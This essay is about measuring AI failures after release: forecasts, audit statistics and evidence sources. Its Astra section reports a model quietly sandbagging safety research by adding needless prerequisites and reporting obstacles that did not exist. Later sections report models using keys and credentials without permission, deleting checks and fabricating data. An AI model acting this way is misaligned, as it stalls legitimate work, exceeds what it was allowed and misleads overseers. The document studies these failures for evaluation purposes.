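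In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend legal protection, or "safe harbours", for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established good practice. They also want anyone who causes real harm to remain liable. Requiring good practice is sensible because an attacker could otherwise claim to be a researcher after getting caught.

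The details of such protection would determine whether surprise tests remain possible. If researchers had to register each test with the developer to qualify, they would reveal its date and their identity. They could instead register the plan with a regulator or another independent body, which would keep it confidential until the test was over. The developer could then confirm that the research was genuine without having had a chance to prepare for the test.

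## Checking test results against use after release

Before release, a developer can use test results to predict how often a failure will occur in use, and publish that rate. If the failure then occurs ten times as often, everyone can see that the test results were misleading. Without a published rate, the developer can describe almost any later failure as one of the rare ones it expected.

### Writing a forecast that can fail

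A forecast needs to specify the type of failure, the kind of traffic, the period, the grader and the range of rates outside which it counts as wrong. For example, a developer could predict that from day 8 to day 21 after release, a specified grader will flag between 2 and 8 in every 100,000 ChatGPT responses for unsafe help with self-harm. If the developer gives only a single number, it can claim that most outcomes were close to the forecast.

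Williams and colleagues checked their replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 against an audit after release, using the same graders. They asked whether the audit found any kind of failure missing from their list, whether each known failure became more or less common as predicted, and how far off each predicted rate was.

The grader has to stay the same because small changes in it can greatly alter the measured rate of a rare failure. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and a new grader raises one more false alarm per 100,000 responses than the old one, the measured rate doubles although the model hasn't changed. OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's scores on its Challenging Prompts because its graders had changed since the original release. A developer that wants a better grader should run the old and new ones on the same responses for a while and publish both results.

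The simplest measure of error is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. By this measure, the replay forecast for emotional reliance was off by a factor of 3.0. For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used a likelihood score, which rewards a forecast for making the observed number of failures probable. When the true rate r is small, a forecast of f incurs an average penalty per response of about

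penalty = r × ln(r / f) − r + f

The penalty is 0.19r for a forecast of half the true rate r, and 0.31r for a forecast of twice the true rate. The penalty is therefore larger for an overestimate than for an underestimate by the same factor, whereas a safety regulator would want it to be larger for the underestimate.

The penalty also grows in proportion to r, so common failures dominate the average. Without fabricated facts, the most common of the 20 failures, replays would have had a better average than the forecast of no change. The team had also mistyped the old model's rate for fabricated facts, which changed the test's result from p = 0.66 to p = 0.20. Neither value is statistically significant, but this one error made the method look considerably more promising. Because an average can depend on one category, developers should publish the forecast, the outcome and the factor of error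 for every failure, and say how many forecasts were too low.

### How much traffic it takes to notice a change

Suppose a developer forecasts that a failure will occur in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and audits 100,000 random conversations every week. If the forecast is exactly right and the grader makes no mistakes, the chance of finding at least one failure in a given week is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

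More than a third of weeks will contain no failures, so an empty week is weak evidence that the rate has fallen.

A developer needs about 900,000 conversations to tell a doubling of the failure rate from chance. At the forecast rate, that many should contain nine failures on average. If the developer raises the alarm at 15 or more, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. If the rate has doubled, the conversations should contain 18 failures on average, and the chance of detecting the doubling is 79%. The test therefore has roughly 80% power at a one-sided significance level of 5%.

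At 100,000 conversations a week, this takes nine weeks, while only about four weeks passed between the releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The calculation also treats the forecast as an exact number. To compare two measured periods, such as this quarter and the last, the developer would need nearly 1.9 million conversations in each.

Bigger changes show up much sooner. The table assumes a weekly audit of 100,000 conversations and an alarm whenever a week's audit finds four or more failures.

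| True rate | Chance of an alarm in one week | Chance of at least one alarm in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2% | 7% |
| Twice the forecast | 14% | 46% |
| Five times the forecast | 73% | Over 99% |
| Ten times the forecast | 99% | Over 99% |

A developer tracking 20 failures like this would get about 20 false alarms a year, so it should take a second sample after an alarm before anyone announces that the product has got worse.

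A running total is better at picking up small, lasting changes. Each week the developer adds that week's number of failures minus 1.44, resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises the alarm if it passes a limit set in advance. The 1.44 (1/ln 2) is the weekly count that would be equally likely at a rate of one failure a week and a rate of two. Four weeks with 2, 3, 2 and 3 failures bring the total to 4.24, although none of those weeks would have triggered the simpler alarm.

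### Rates that move after release

Combining nine weeks of audits makes sense only if the failure rate stays roughly constant, and it often doesn't. Williams and colleagues compared how much failure rates varied within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with how much they changed from one model to the next. The median change was larger within a deployment, but above the 75th percentile, changes between models were larger.

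One reason is that a deployed product keeps changing. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, and the comparison can't separate their effects from changes in what users asked. Chance probably also explains some of the movement. The GPT-5 sample averages about 14,000 conversations a week, and GPT-5 failed on self-harm in 5.6 of every 100,000 responses. At one response per conversation, that is less than one expected failure a week, so the weekly rate would jump between zero and more than double the average even if nothing had changed. The weekly rate is much more informative for fabricated facts, which are dozens of times as common.

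A forecast that looks accurate in the second and third weeks after release may be wrong by the third month. If a failure's true rate in a typical week differs from its long-run average by 30%, an audit of a single week will be off by about 30%, however many conversations it includes. Auditing four weeks reduces this error to about 15% if the weekly rates vary independently. Rates in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, so it is better to spread the audits over several months.

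To find out why the failure rate has changed, a developer can also have the current product respond to the same random set of older conversations each week, and grade those responses alongside the live traffic. If failures rise on the old conversations, the product has probably changed. If they rise only in live traffic, users are probably asking for different things, although a browser or other tool that behaves differently in the replay could also be the cause.

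Drift affects both the forecast and the check. Williams and colleagues drew old conversations from a long period, hoping for broad coverage, but later suspected that using only the most recent ones would have reduced the error.

### What staff noticed about GPT-6 Astra

These calculations all assume that the developer knows which failure to count. OpenAI learned of an important failure in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, from its own staff's complaints.

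In the safety overview published with Astra in September 2026, OpenAI called the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

By then, OpenAI knew of a problem with Astra, which it first noticed on 20 August, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account of the report OpenAI posted on 4 November. The report, which thezvi quotes at length, describes Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. One researcher's project made no progress for days, then moved quickly after a switch to another model. OpenAI's automated checks had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment, so the number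 of flags can fall by half even while a failure that the checks don't recognise becomes more common.

OpenAI then built a test for what the staff had described. It made two versions of each coding task, changing only the names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. The test used a hidden list of criteria to measure how much of the work a model did. Astra met about 16% of the criteria in the capabilities version and about 10% in the safety version, or roughly 40% fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

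Open refusals explained little of the gap. IT之家 reports that it was still 5 percentage points without them, and 4.7 after OpenAI also removed attempts in which Astra stated in its reasoning that it had decided to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every attempt in which Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This is consistent with ethical unease lowering Astra's effort but doesn't prove it, because the doubts may have been concentrated in tasks that Astra would have done badly anyway. Removing attempts from one side of a matched comparison also means the remaining tasks no longer match.

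Marcus Williams, who led the replay study, said OpenAI had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He said a simpler explanation was that Astra treated the tasks as "sketchy" and underperformed instead of refusing openly. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which supports this explanation. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence decisions about its release, though it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders used in training scored quiet underperformance above both refusal and full effort, but OpenAI hasn't established that this grader caused the underperformance.

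According to thezvi, silent sabotage of safety research is about as misaligned as a model can be. The evidence points more towards excessive caution than towards a plan, but the harm to the researcher is the same. Their project stalls, and they may wrongly conclude that a safety method doesn't work. The researcher Neel Nanda objected to explaining the behavior as caution, arguing that a well-aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help.

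OpenAI also looked for the failure in employees' everyday use. In 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, Astra's reasoning included an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. These figures are lower bounds on how often the failure occurred, because such explicit decisions accounted for less than half of the gap in the matched test. An auditor would need about 11,000 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the one-sided 5% level. The auditor would also have to think of dividing requests by subject, because an overall rate would hide the difference.

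OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. Employees are unusually well placed to notice and report failures, because they use the model all day, can compare it with others, and know whom to tell. But they mostly see the problems of people who write software or do research, who use chatbots quite differently from, for example, a lonely teenager.

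### Where the evidence comes from

Four sources of evidence are available once a product is in use. An auditor can sample conversations at random, users can complain, developers or others can write up incidents, and users can donate their conversations to researchers.

| Source | What it detects best | Main bias | Privacy cost | Can outsiders use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | How often known failures occur, including ones users don't notice | Missing conversations; the grader's mistakes | High, because people or programs read chats that nobody reported | Seldom, unless the developer or the law gives access |
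| User reports | Sudden or obvious failures, including some very rare ones | People report what they notice and dislike | Fairly low, because users choose what to send | Public complaints only |
| Incident reports | Severe or strange failures, and how they happened | The author chooses which incidents to publish | Low if the author removes personal details | Yes |
| Donated data | Common failures, and differences between products | Volunteers differ from other users and may hold back embarrassing chats | Moderate, because donors consent but the people they mention don't | Yes |

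Of the four, only random audits can give a trustworthy rate, and even they miss some of the traffic. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out temporary chats and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. This protects privacy, but someone with a sensitive problem may well choose a temporary chat. If the missing conversations are 20% of traffic and fail three times as often as the rest, the overall rate is 1.4 times what the audit finds.

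Audits of agents are also difficult because one task can produce a very long record. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use to search these records also need evaluation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, investigators relied on other agents to look for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this introduced its own biases.

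The number of user reports depends on how often a failure occurs and how likely users are to report it. If users report 1 in 100 cases of absurd flattery but only 1 in 10,000 invented facts, equal numbers of complaints would mean invented facts were 100 times as common. Press coverage can also multiply reports without any change in the product. Complaints exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but they don't provide a failure rate.

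Individual complaints can still be useful leads. thezvi recounts one made in September by keltan, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about dangers from AI. keltan complained of subtle mistakes in videos that Astra helped make for the institute. For a youth arts project, keltan and Astra had made about 20 usable videos in an hour. The difference resembles what OpenAI later reported, but keltan also admitted to disliking OpenAI, and the two sets of videos may have differed in difficulty. The complaint alone justified little more than a matched test.

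Incident reports can describe in detail how a failure happened, which a failure rate can't. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* covers six incidents that OpenAI published in September 2026 under a new system for disclosing misalignment. In one, a model answering questions about earnings in a California county used an exposed access key without permission, still couldn't find the figures, and made them up. In another, an agent couldn't cite a web page for its list of lakes, so it uploaded the list to the internet and cited that. But OpenAI chose which incidents to publish, and without a count of the tasks they came from, six incidents can't show whether such behaviour is common.

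Donated conversations are outsiders' best chance of estimating rates without the developer's help. WildChat's conversations predate current products, so checking a current product after release requires new donors. Suppose 1,000 volunteers each give 100 conversations, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, so the 100,000 conversations contain about as much information as 17,000 from different people. Recruiting more volunteers and taking fewer conversations from each would make the estimate more precise and intrude less on each donor's privacy.

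### Which question each method answers

In an account published in December 2026, OpenAI divides the ways it measures alignment into fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents try to make a model misbehave. Each method measures something different, and a developer can easily present the results of one as if they settled what another is meant to measure.

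Fixed tests use the same tasks for each model, so OpenAI can compare one model with the next and see whether a known problem has become better or worse. For GPT-6.2, the tests cover getting around restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking destructive or unauthorised actions, carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents, and breaking OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. But fixed tests cover only problems that someone has already thought of, and a scenario that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

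Observation shows what a model does in the situations it meets. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue, change or pause training. Observation can measure how often a failure happens if the samples are random and the grader is fixed. It is poorly suited to finding very rare disasters, and somebody may already have been harmed by the time one is detected.

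Adversarial auditing tests whether a determined auditor can get the model to misbehave at all. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a repost of a Japanese news article, lists some findings from OpenAI's auditing agents, including models that used another person's credentials to finish a task, deleted checks that were holding up their work, or made up substitute data without telling the user. As РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) notes, the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often the misbehavior occurs in use. A clean audit may mean that the model is safe or that the auditors were weak, so a developer reporting one should say how much effort went into it and whether the same auditors can find faults planted in other models.

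The methods are most useful when findings from one are used in the others. If an auditing agent catches a model inventing data, the developer can count how often this happens in random samples of traffic. If the failure turns up there, the developer can add it to the fixed tests and publish an expected rate before the next release. The investigation of Astra's underperformance followed similar steps, from staff complaints to a matched test and then to a count in daily use. The matched test can now show whether the next model has the same fault, as long as OpenAI keeps checking the result against its researchers' experience at work.
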